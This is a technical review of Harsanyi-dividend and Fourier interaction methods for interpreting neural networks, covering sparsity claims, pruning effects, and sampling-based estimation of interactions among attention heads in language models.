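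A threshold set relative to the largest dividend can be misleading. For the exact parity function, with an input of ten ones and a baseline of zeros, each single digit has a dividend of 1, which is the full range of the output. But the dividend of all ten digits is −512, so a 5% threshold is 25.6, and every dividend up to order 5 counts as negligible.

Ren and colleagues call the dividends below the threshold noisy patterns. They argue that most of these are truly zero, since a sum of many terms would rarely be tiny but non-zero by chance. Yet they also report that the strengths below the threshold decline roughly exponentially, which suggests a continuous range rather than two separate groups. Their tables give counts, but not the error that remains after adding up only the salient dividends. A thousand dividends that are each 4% of the largest could add up to 40 times its size, although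 in practice many would cancel.

### What the fitting and the baseline add

The counts come from slightly altered coalition values. Errors in these values grow in the dividends, because a dividend of order s combines 2^s values. Ren and colleagues therefore let each value change by up to 4% of v(N) − v(∅) and chose the changes that minimized the total size of the dividends. This is reasonable, because a sparse game that close to every measured value is a useful description. But the permitted changes are large compared with high-order dividends. A dividend of order 5 combines 32 values, so the changes could shift it by up to 128% of v(N) − v(∅).

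Other papers by the group also fit OR terms, using the method of Li and Zhang. The fit starts by assigning half of each coalition value to the AND part and half to the OR part. One adjustable number per coalition then moves some of the value from one part to the other:

v_AND(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T)

v_OR(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T)

The fit minimizes the total size of all terms. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses the same procedure and the same division into salient interactions and noisy patterns.

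For ten players, this gives 1,024 adjustable numbers, or 2,048 if the coalition values may also change, for a table with 1,024 entries. Some sparsity is then automatic, because linear programming shows that the smallest possible total never requires more than about 1,024 of the roughly 2,046 AND and OR terms. Even a table of random numbers would therefore leave about half of the terms at zero. The group typically reports only 50 to 150 salient terms, but a fair test would apply the same fit and threshold to random tables.

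The baseline also affects sparsity. Three-way parity has seven non-zero dividends with a baseline of zero and only two with random replacement. Ren and colleagues mention related work that uses sparsity to define the best baseline value. A researcher who selects a baseline this way cannot present the sparsity as an independent discovery about the network.

Experiments usually use only about ten players, because each additional player doubles the number of times the network must be run. This limits the conclusions in two ways. The theorem concerns growth with n, which an experiment with n fixed at ten cannot test. And because the 20 or more other words of each passage stay intact, a low-order dividend may come from a pattern that involves many words. Ren and colleagues varied the size of the players in images of handwritten digits, from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, and found no clear effect on sparsity.

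Chen and colleagues studied image generators using nine players, chosen at random from patches on the main object in each image. In four generators, most elements of the OR terms were close to zero, and the terms reproduced the measured features with an error of about 0.3% to 0.5%. A complete set of OR terms fits any table exactly, so the small error supports sparsity only if the largest terms alone can achieve it.

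### Are salient dividends concepts?

An earlier version of the paper by Ren and colleagues had "Sparse Symbolic Concepts" in its title, where the later version has "Sparse Interaction Primitives". The later version still uses the language of concepts, but leaves aside the question of what a concept is for human thinking. It names three properties that dividends should have in order to represent a network's inference patterns:

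- few dividends are salient for a given input;
- the dividends reproduce the score for every coalition;
- inputs of the same category share salient dividends.

The dividends of any game reproduce all of its scores, so the fact that a network's dividends do this is no evidence. Overlap between the patterns found for different inputs is more informative. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and Zhang that found considerable overlap between inputs of the same category. In a network that recognizes three-dimensional shapes, for example, the light and the front wheel of a motorbike usually had a positive joint dividend. Ren and colleagues also argue that overlap follows from sparsity, since a network would otherwise need an enormous number of patterns for all its inputs. But a network could use only a few patterns for each input and still use very different ones for different inputs, so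 overlap has to be measured separately.

Even a stable, shared dividend need not correspond to a pattern that the network detects. The same shape network usually had a negative dividend for the front wheel, back frame and middle frame together. The combination may count against "motorbike", or the dividend may correct for overlapping pairs, like the triple dividend of −2 in the rule that requires any two of three heads. Ren and colleagues themselves write that it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network.

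### A network built from dividends

A network can be designed so that its units correspond exactly to dividends. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) does this by requiring that each unit's output depend only on a particular set of input variables, its receptive field, and that the output be zero whenever any variable in that field is ablated.

To meet these requirements, each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of selected earlier units. It outputs this sum, or 0 if the sum is negative or any of the selected units is inactive. The network learns which earlier units to select. A unit's receptive field is the union of the selected units' receptive fields. If an ablation removes a variable from this field, at least one of the selected units becomes inactive, so the unit itself does too.

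For a given input, each unit is a unanimity game multiplied by a number, so its only non-zero dividend belongs to its receptive field. The final score is a weighted sum of all units, and the dividend of S is the sum of the weighted outputs of the units whose receptive field is S. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among the variables in its field gives exact Shapley values. This takes one ordinary run of the network, whereas computing them from the definition requires 2ⁿ runs. The earlier ShapNet also computes exact Shapley values in a single pass, but only allows interactions among a few inputs, typically four.

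HarsanyiNet is sparse by design, because a network with 500 units can have at most 500 non-zero dividends besides the constant. But it would need at least 1,023 units to compute an OR of ten inputs, which has 1,023 non-zero dividends, while an ordinary network could compute it with one. HarsanyiNet's sparsity is not evidence about how many non-zero dividends an existing transformer has.

### How pruning changes interactions

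Pruning removes parameters from a trained network, usually to save memory or computation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, fitted AND and OR terms before and after pruning, and counted a term as preserved if it was still present with the same sign. They called orders 1 to 3 low and all other orders high.

The players for two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, were ten patches of an early layer's output. The task had ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

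| | Light pruning | Heavier pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | up to 14.6% | 39.7% |
| Parameters removed, VGG-19 | up to 59.8% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy | about 92.1% | about 10.3% |
| Low-order strength preserved | 82% | 10% |
| High-order strength preserved | 30% | 1% |
| Share of removed strength that cancelled | 96% | 75% |

Further pruning changed little. Li and colleagues found a similar difference in ten larger networks, including four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where they skipped one block of layers or deleted 3% to 15% of the hidden dimensions. About 70% of low-order strength survived when these changes did little damage, compared with about 40% when they did serious damage. High-order strength fell to between 10% and 15% in both cases.

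They conclude that the loss of low-order interactions directly causes the drop in performance. Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because the score is the sum of its terms. If the removed terms have a total strength of 10 and 96% of it cancels, their sum is only 0.4, so losing them can hardly change the score. Removing terms that do not cancel would normally change the score, but not necessarily, because the score also depends on changes in the remaining terms and on newly emerged terms.

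High-order terms may also disappear first because they are harder to measure. If pruning changed every coalition value by a small independent random amount, a dividend of order 10 would typically change about 23 times as much as a dividend of order 1. Adding random noise of similar size to the unpruned network's scores would test how much of the pattern this explains.

Li and colleagues also compared each network with an independently trained one. The interactions that both networks shared were almost all of order 1 to 3, which makes low-order terms more likely to reflect the task. However, the fits can be very sensitive to the split between AND and OR terms, so the group fits two networks jointly when comparing them. Two terms of size 1 add 3 to the quantity this joint fit minimizes if their signs match and 4 if they differ, so the fit favours agreement and may account for some of the measured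 overlap.

The strong cancellation could also loosen the sparsity theorem's bound. If 96% of the strength at one order cancelled, |η(k)| would be 0.04, and the bound would be 25 times larger than without cancellation. Ren and colleagues use 1/n as a reference value for |η(k)|, which is 0.1 for ten players. Li and colleagues' measure of cancellation is not quite equivalent to |η(k)|, because it combines AND and OR terms from all orders.

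### Whether the conditions could hold for ablated heads

None of these experiments uses attention heads as players. Li and colleagues treat the network as a whole, and they distinguish this approach from research on individual heads and neurons. They did ablate part of the network by skipping a block of layers, but they then measured interactions among words or patches, not among blocks.

The argument for gradual decline also applies poorly to attention heads. A language model sees many short or incomplete texts during training, so it may learn to handle missing words, but it doesn't normally run with half of its heads set to their average output.

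Backup heads are most likely to violate the order limit, because an OR has nonzero dividends at every order up to the number of heads. They make the gradual-decline condition easier to satisfy, because the score falls slowly as heads are ablated. The same backup that makes a network very robust to ablation can therefore give it a long list of dividends. Fitting OR terms as well would shorten the list for a pure OR, but the result would then depend on how the output is split between AND and OR terms.

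Unnatural activations can violate the order limit even without backup. Suppose each of ten heads adds 1 point, but the network with all ten ablated behaves oddly and scores 0.2 points too low. Each single head then has a dividend of 1.2, each pair −0.2, each triple +0.2, and so on up to order 10. All 1,023 non-empty coalitions exceed the 5% threshold because of that one score. The averages still rise, and gradual decline holds with p = 1. Allowing each coalition value to change by 4% of the total effect, as Ren and colleagues do, would correct this and leave ten dividends of 1. It would not help if heavily ablated networks differed from normal operation by much more than 4%.

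The ten-head game on GPT-2 small gives a partial check of gradual decline. The average solo gain is about 0.2 logits, so with p = 1.5, the top of the range for words, all ten heads together could add at most about 0.2 × 10^1.5 = 6.3 logits. The full model's logit difference is typically about 3.6, so the full set of ten heads passes unless ablating them lowers the difference below about −2.7. Smaller coalitions could still fail. Rising averages are less certain when the list of heads includes Negative Name Movers, because leaving these heads intact can lower the score.

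The 1,024 coalition values from that experiment would be enough for a full test. Averaging them by the number of intact heads would test the conditions of rising averages and gradual decline, and a Möbius transform would give the dividends, from which the salient ones could be counted. For longer lists, Ren and colleagues suggest estimating the averages from a random sample of coalitions of each size. This avoids computing the complete table but does not check the order limit.

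## Estimating dividends from a sample of ablations

A complete table is practical for ten heads, but three layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have 96 heads and so 2⁹⁶ coalitions, or about 8 × 10²⁸. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about 1.7 seconds per coalition on this model. At that rate, the complete table would take about 4 × 10²¹ years.

Computing a single dividend takes far fewer runs than computing all of them. A pair needs four runs and a group of ten needs 1,024, however many other heads are on the list. But 96 heads form 4,560 pairs and about 11 trillion groups of ten, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance which of them have large dividends.

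### How noise grows with the order

A measured coalition value is an average over a limited number of prompts, so it has sampling error. Suppose the errors of different coalitions are independent and each has variance σ². A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ coalition values. Their variances add regardless of sign, so the dividend's variance is 2ᵏσ². Its standard deviation is about 1.4σ for a single head, 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a group of ten.

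More prompts reduce the error, but the number needed grows rapidly with the order of the dividend. Measuring a dividend of order k as precisely as one coalition value takes 2ᵏ times as many prompts for each of 2ᵏ coalitions. This requires 4ᵏ times as many model runs as one coalition value, or about a million times as many for a group of ten. If the score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, 1,000 prompts per coalition give each value an error of about 0.03 logits, but the dividend of order ten has an error of about 1 logit.

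### Running related coalitions on the same inputs

This calculation assumes that each coalition is tested on its own prompts. If all 2ᵏ coalitions share the same prompts, an unusually easy prompt raises all their scores, and the alternating sum cancels the common part. If the errors of any two coalitions have correlation ρ, the dividend's variance is 2ᵏσ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, the standard deviation for a group of ten falls from 32σ to 3.2σ, though it still grows with order.

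Because the Möbius transform is linear, the experimenter can also compute the dividend for each prompt and then average the results. The spread of these dividends across prompts gives the error of the average without any assumption about correlations.

Aghilar and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of players under the name "diamond sampling". For players i and j and a context C, they measure all four coalitions in the discrete derivative with the same replacement samples for the ablated players. Let V be the sum of the variances of the four scores. Let A be the sum of the covariances between runs that differ by one player, and let D be the same sum for runs that differ by two. With K such diamonds, the variance of the estimated interaction is

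[V − 2(A − D)] / K

Four independent sets of runs of the same size would give V/K, so coupling helps only when A is larger than D. Coupling can also increase the variance. If the four scores vary in the pattern +e, −e, −e, +e, the alternating sum adds these errors, and the variance is four times as large as with independent runs. Aghilar and colleagues found that coupling raised the variance by about a sixth in a small network trained on three-way parity.

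On the ten-head game in GPT-2 small, coupling reduced the variance for all 45 pairs. The variance without coupling was between 108 and 9,807 times as large as with it, with a median ratio of 886. Aghilar and colleagues calculated these ratios from values already averaged over prompts, so the ratios reflect the choice of context and do not show how much shared prompts help. Their independent estimate takes its four values from four unrelated contexts, whereas the coupled one takes them from a single context. Using a single context reduces the variance of an index that averages a pair's interaction over contexts. It does not reduce the variance of a pair's dividend, because the context there is always empty. Aghilar and colleagues give no ratios for groups of three or more.

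### What unrun coalitions leave open

The value v(S) enters the dividend of S and of every larger coalition that contains S. If the run that measures v(S) is missing, we can't determine any of these dividends without assuming something about the game, even if the other measurements have no noise.

Random sampling almost never includes the coalitions that low-order dividends depend on. If each of 96 heads is intact with probability ½, more than 99.9% of the sampled coalitions have between 32 and 64 intact heads, but a pair's dividend depends only on coalitions with at most two. Estimating it from such a sample requires extrapolating from half-ablated networks to almost completely ablated ones.

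The usual assumption is that all dividends above some order d are zero. For 96 heads, counting the empty coalition, d = 1 leaves 97 unknown dividends, d = 2 leaves 4,657 and d = 3 leaves 147,537. Each run gives one linear equation in these unknowns, because its score is the sum of the dividends of all groups of up to d heads that it leaves intact.

A system with at least as many equations as unknown dividends may still not have a unique solution. Behnam studied this problem for the memories that an AI agent retrieves, and the same algebra applies with intact heads in place of retrieved memories. The runs determine a weighted sum of dividends, such as a Shapley value, if and only if its vector of weights is a linear combination of the rows of the equation system. An experimenter can check this before measuring any scores.

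A common design leaves the same number of heads intact in every run, but such runs do not determine any Shapley value, no matter how many there are. For example, if only the two-head coalitions of the three-head game are measured, AB, AC and BC score 2, 5 and 4. Assuming d = 1, a baseline of 0 with worths of 1.5, 0.5 and 3.5 for A, B and C fits all three scores, and so does a baseline of 1 with worths of 1, 0 and 3. Behnam shows that determining every dividend up to order d requires coalitions of at least d + 1 different sizes, although this alone may not be enough. Heads that are always ablated together cause a similar problem, because a first-order fit can determine only the sum of their worths. In all these cases, standard regression software returns a number for each head without indicating that the data do not support it.

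Adding the empty coalition, with its score of 1, selects the second solution in the three-head example. This solution fits all four runs exactly but gives wrong scores for other coalitions. It predicts 4 with only C intact, where the true score is 1, and 5 for the full model, where the true score is 6. The order limit was false, and there were no extra runs to test it against. With more runs than unknowns, the leftover error gives some warning of a false limit, but the coefficients still absorb part of the higher-order dividends. If all coalitions are equally likely to be sampled, a least-squares fit up to order d estimates the Faith-Banzhaf scores, which equal the dividends only if the order limit is true.

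### Recovering a few non-zero dividends

An alternative is to assume that only K dividends are non-zero, without knowing which. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that finds them without trying every group. The algorithm is built on a small game with b switches, each of which controls a chosen set of heads. A head is ablated if any switch that controls it is off, and all other heads stay intact.

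1. Run all 2ᵇ settings of the switches and apply the fast Möbius transform to the scores. Each dividend of the small game is the sum of the original dividends of all coalitions whose members are controlled by exactly that set of switches.
2. Look for sums that contain only one non-zero dividend, which Kang and colleagues call singletons. To find them, repeat the runs with extra heads ablated. A singleton either keeps its value or drops to zero, and it drops to zero exactly when an extra ablated head belongs to its coalition. The pattern of drops therefore identifies the coalition.
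3. Repeat with other sets of switches, so that dividends that fell into the same sum are likely to separate.
4. Subtract each identified dividend from every other sum that contains it. This can leave a single dividend in a sum that previously had two, so return to step 2 until nothing new appears.

An invented game with six heads shows the steps. Its only non-zero dividends are m(14) = 3, m(156) = −1 and m(35) = 2.

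| Switches control | Sum with neither switched head | Sum with a switched head |
|---|---|---|
| heads 1 and 2 | m(35) = 2 | head 1: m(14) + m(156) = 2 |
| heads 2 and 4 | m(35) + m(156) = 1 | head 4: m(14) = 3 |

The experimenter sees only the totals. In the first row, the total for dividends that include neither switched head drops to 0 when head 3 or head 5 is also ablated and otherwise stays at 2, so it is m(35). The total for head 1 is also 2, but ablating head 4 changes it to −1. A single dividend would either stay at 2 or drop to 0, so this total contains more than one. The second row isolates m(14) = 3. Subtracting it from the first row's total of 2 leaves −1, and the extra ablations show that this is m(156). The procedure uses 26 of the 64 possible runs, and the saving grows quickly with the number of heads.

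The number of switches, b, should be chosen so that 2ᵇ is roughly equal to K. If K dividends fall at random into K sums, about 37% of them are alone in their sum, and the subtractions in step 4 can isolate most of the others. Identifying a coalition by ablating one extra head at a time takes about n repetitions, so the total number of runs grows in proportion to Kn. For 100 non-zero dividends and 96 heads, this is 9,600 runs multiplied by a constant factor. All the runs can be planned in advance and done in parallel.

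Kang and colleagues prove exact recovery only in the limit of many players, and only when the K coalitions are drawn at random from all subsets. A random subset of 96 heads has about 48 members, so this version suits games with interactions among dozens of heads but would work badly for pairs. With seven individually switched heads, about 86% of all pairs contain none of them, so the dividends of those pairs would all be added into the same sum.

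A second version assumes that the coalitions are random subsets of at most t players. Its switches control larger, overlapping sets of heads, chosen using designs from group testing, which was first proposed for screening soldiers' pooled blood samples for syphilis. A pooled sample is positive if at least one soldier is infected, just as a dividend disappears if a switch ablates at least one member of its coalition. The number of runs grows only as Kt log n, or about 2,000 for K = 100 and t = 3, again apart from a constant.

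Kang and colleagues tested the sparsity assumption on three models with about 20 inputs each: a breast cancer classifier, a sentiment classifier and a model that answers multiple-choice questions. A few thousand of the roughly one million dividends reproduced almost all of the variation in each model's output. Even so, a few thousand dividends times 20 inputs comes to tens of thousands of runs. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions are unlikely to be scattered at random. Attention heads that back each other up are a further difficulty, because OR relations have many nonzero dividends.

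### Why later methods use the Fourier basis

A year later, much of the same group abandoned the Möbius basis for estimation. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because the basis amplifies noise. SPEX instead estimates Fourier coefficients:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_{S⊆N} (−1)^{|S∩T|} v(S)

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆N} (−1)^{|S∩T|} F(T)

A Fourier term adds F(T) to the score when an even number of T's members are intact and subtracts it when an odd number are. Every coalition therefore helps estimate every coefficient. With M random runs, the error in each estimated coefficient is about the spread of the scores divided by √M, regardless of the coefficient's order. The basis is orthogonal, so dropping a term raises the average squared error by exactly F(T)².

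The Fourier coefficients and the dividends contain the same information. To convert one into the other, write the sign that player i contributes as 1 − 2x_i, with x_i as in the multilinear polynomial. Multiplying these factors for all players in T and collecting the terms for each group S gives

m(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T⊇S} F(T)

In the three-head game, F(AB) = −0.375 and F(ABC) = 0.125, so m(AB) = 4 × (−0.25) = −1, as before.

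The Möbius and Fourier bases suit different functions. An AND of k players has only one nonzero dividend, but its Fourier form has 2ᵏ terms, because each x_i equals (1 − s_i)/2, where s_i = ±1 is its sign, and expanding the product gives one term for every subset of the k players.

| Function of k players | Non-zero dividends | Non-zero Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, of size 1 | 2ᵏ, each of size 1/2ᵏ |
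| OR | 2ᵏ − 1, each of size 1 | 2ᵏ, all of size 1/2ᵏ except the constant |
| Parity, zero baseline | 2ᵏ − 1, of sizes up to 2ᵏ⁻¹ | 2, each of size ½ |

The Fourier basis treats AND and OR alike because it is symmetric between the intact and ablated states. But for an AND of ten heads, all 1,024 terms are about 0.001 in size, so a method that keeps only large terms would discard the whole interaction. Random runs would rarely reveal it anyway, because all ten heads are intact in only one run in 1,024, and a sample of 500 runs would include no such run about 61% of the time.

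Small errors in Fourier coefficients can become large errors in dividends. Suppose an experimenter estimates all coefficients up to order 3 for 96 heads from 5,000 random runs, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each coefficient then has an error of about 0.14 points. If these errors are independent, they produce the following errors in the dividends.

| Group | Coefficients in the sum for its dividend | Error of its Banzhaf index | Error of its dividend |
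|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 4,561 | 0.3 points | 19 points |
| Pair | 95 | 0.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Triple | 1 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

The Banzhaf index of a group depends only on the group's own coefficient, whereas its dividend also depends on the coefficients of all larger groups that contain it. This is why the dividend estimates are least accurate for single heads here. A single head's dividend measures its effect when the other 95 heads are ablated, and the sample contains no ablations close to that. Keeping only a few hundred coefficients reduces the random error but adds systematic error from the omitted terms.

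### How SPEX and ProxySPEX find the large terms

SPEX follows the same overall plan as the Möbius algorithm. It runs small games in which many Fourier terms fall into the same sum, finds the sums dominated by one term, and passes the results between three such designs. To identify a term, SPEX flips the state of a chosen set of heads in every run, from intact to ablated or the reverse. The term's coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the term's members. Repeating this with different sets produces a string of signs that encodes which heads belong to the term.

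With noisy scores, some of these signs will be wrong. SPEX therefore chooses the flips from an error-correcting code, so that a decoder can recover the group despite several errors. SPEX uses about 3 × 2ᵇ × t log n runs, with b = 8 and t = 5 in the experiments, which is roughly 20,000 runs for 100 players.

ProxySPEX reduces this number about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction among several players usually comes with large interactions among smaller groups of the same players. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples each of sentiment classification and image captioning, where the players were words and image patches. They took the groups of players with the largest Fourier terms and removed one player at a time from each. The Fourier term of the smaller group was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

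The method has four steps:

1. Run random coalitions, with each player equally likely to be intact or ablated.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones.
3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks above.
4. Optionally refit these coefficients to the measured scores.

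A tree finds an interaction by splitting on one player and then on another within a branch, so the first split is justified only if the first player has some effect. This works for hierarchical interactions, but the trees performed poorly in simulations with ten isolated interactions of five players each. The four-player game in which every semivalue is zero could cause the same difficulty, because no single split improves the fit.

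### ProxySPEX on 96 attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied the method to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They separately studied three groups of 96 heads, in layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. The score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each group they ran 5,000 random coalitions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

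They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. For comparison, they fitted a LASSO to the same runs, with one coefficient per head. A LASSO is a linear regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients, so that most become zero. They also tried the best of 5,000 random coalitions of the required size. ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than both methods at every level and in all three groups of layers. Since the LASSO was fitted to the same runs, this is fairly direct evidence that the interactions helped to choose heads. However, the test is small, so each question counts for 0.9 percentage points.

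To choose the heads, Butler and colleagues converted the fitted Fourier function into dividends so that standard optimization software could solve the problem. Inaccurate individual dividends do little harm here because errors that are large for a nearly empty coalition can cancel for the fuller coalitions that the search compares.

The fitted function also shows how much of the variation in accuracy comes from interactions, measured as their share of the energy (the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients). This share rose markedly from the early to the late layers, especially for interactions between heads in the same layer.

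Part of the within-layer energy comes from the ablation method. Butler and colleagues set the outputs of ablated heads to zero and multiplied the layer's output by 32 divided by the number of intact heads. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many others in its layer are intact. In a layer with two heads that each write 1 unit, the rescaled output would be 2 with either head or both, which is an OR relation even if the heads compute independently. The rescaling applied at all depths, so it does not by itself explain the increase towards the late layers. Accuracy is a nonlinear score, so it can also create interactions. Repeating the runs without rescaling, and with a logit difference as the score, would show how much of the energy remains.

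### A first-order method with fewer runs

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the few attention heads whose removal most damages one ability, such as arithmetic. They ablated random sets of heads, choosing the sets so that each head was ablated about equally often. They then fitted a LASSO with one coefficient per head and no interaction terms, so interactions count as noise. If only k of N heads matter and their effects add up, the number of runs needs to grow only as k log(N/k), because most coefficients are zero.

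Sampling took far fewer runs than testing every head. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 100 runs identified five heads whose removal lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 48.4 points. Ablating each of the 1,024 heads separately, then removing the five most damaging, lowered it by 47.9 points. A greedy search, which retests all heads after each choice, lowered it by 55.4 points but took 5,120 runs.

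Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX on the same model. Each method chose five heads to ablate.

| Method | Runs | Heads searched | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| First-order | 300 | 1,024 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| First-order | 100 | 1,024 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

The first-order method did about as well with fewer runs and more than ten times as many heads to search. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because it had only a tenth of the 5,000 runs that Butler and colleagues used for a group of this size. But it also had an advantage, because it searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two heads that matter most for mathematics. Ablating these two heads lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points, so either method could achieve most of its effect by finding them.

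The figures also have no error bars, and the first-order results vary a good deal. In another experiment using 300 runs, Bair and colleagues report an average loss of 52.4 points on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 3.9 over three repetitions. That loss is 11 points larger than in the comparison, where the two methods differ by only 0.8. A fairer test would give both methods the same runs on the same heads, as Butler and colleagues did with the LASSO.

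Interactions may have helped in one study and seemed unnecessary in the other because the studies address different questions. When two heads cause most of the damage, a rough ranking is enough, and errors in the other coefficients hardly matter. Pruning a large share of the heads requires predicting how the remaining heads perform together, which depends on whether one of them can replace another.

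Joint effects can matter even when searching for a few important heads. For generating swear words, ablating the five heads that were most damaging separately lowered performance by 59.9 points, while the heads found by greedy search lowered it by 87.5. The heads chosen by the first-order fit, using 200 runs, lowered it by 85.4. The fit's coefficients come from runs in which other heads are also ablated, so they can include some of the effect of losing a head and its backup together. For rhyming, however, the fit did worse than separate ablations, with a drop of 34.5 points compared with 43.4, and greedy search reached 59.3.

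Random ablation also becomes less informative when a few heads are essential. Bair and colleagues found two heads in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B where ablating either one alone lowers mathematics performance by about 81 points. If each head were ablated in half of the runs, three quarters of the runs would lack at least one of them, and accuracy in those runs would be too low to show what the other heads do. A sample for estimating interactions should therefore keep such heads intact or ablate far fewer heads per run.

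To check whether interactions are worth estimating, one can compare a model that includes them with a first-order model on runs left out of the fit. If the interaction model predicts these scores no better, the extra terms are of little use for coalitions of that kind. If it predicts them clearly better, a reasonable next step is to choose about ten heads and measure all their coalitions. A first-order search with 300 runs followed by a complete table of 1,024 would take about a quarter of the 5,000 runs used for one group of layers, and it would give the dividends of those ten heads without an order limit or a sparsity assumption. The first-order search could still miss heads whose separate effects average to zero, even if they interact strongly.
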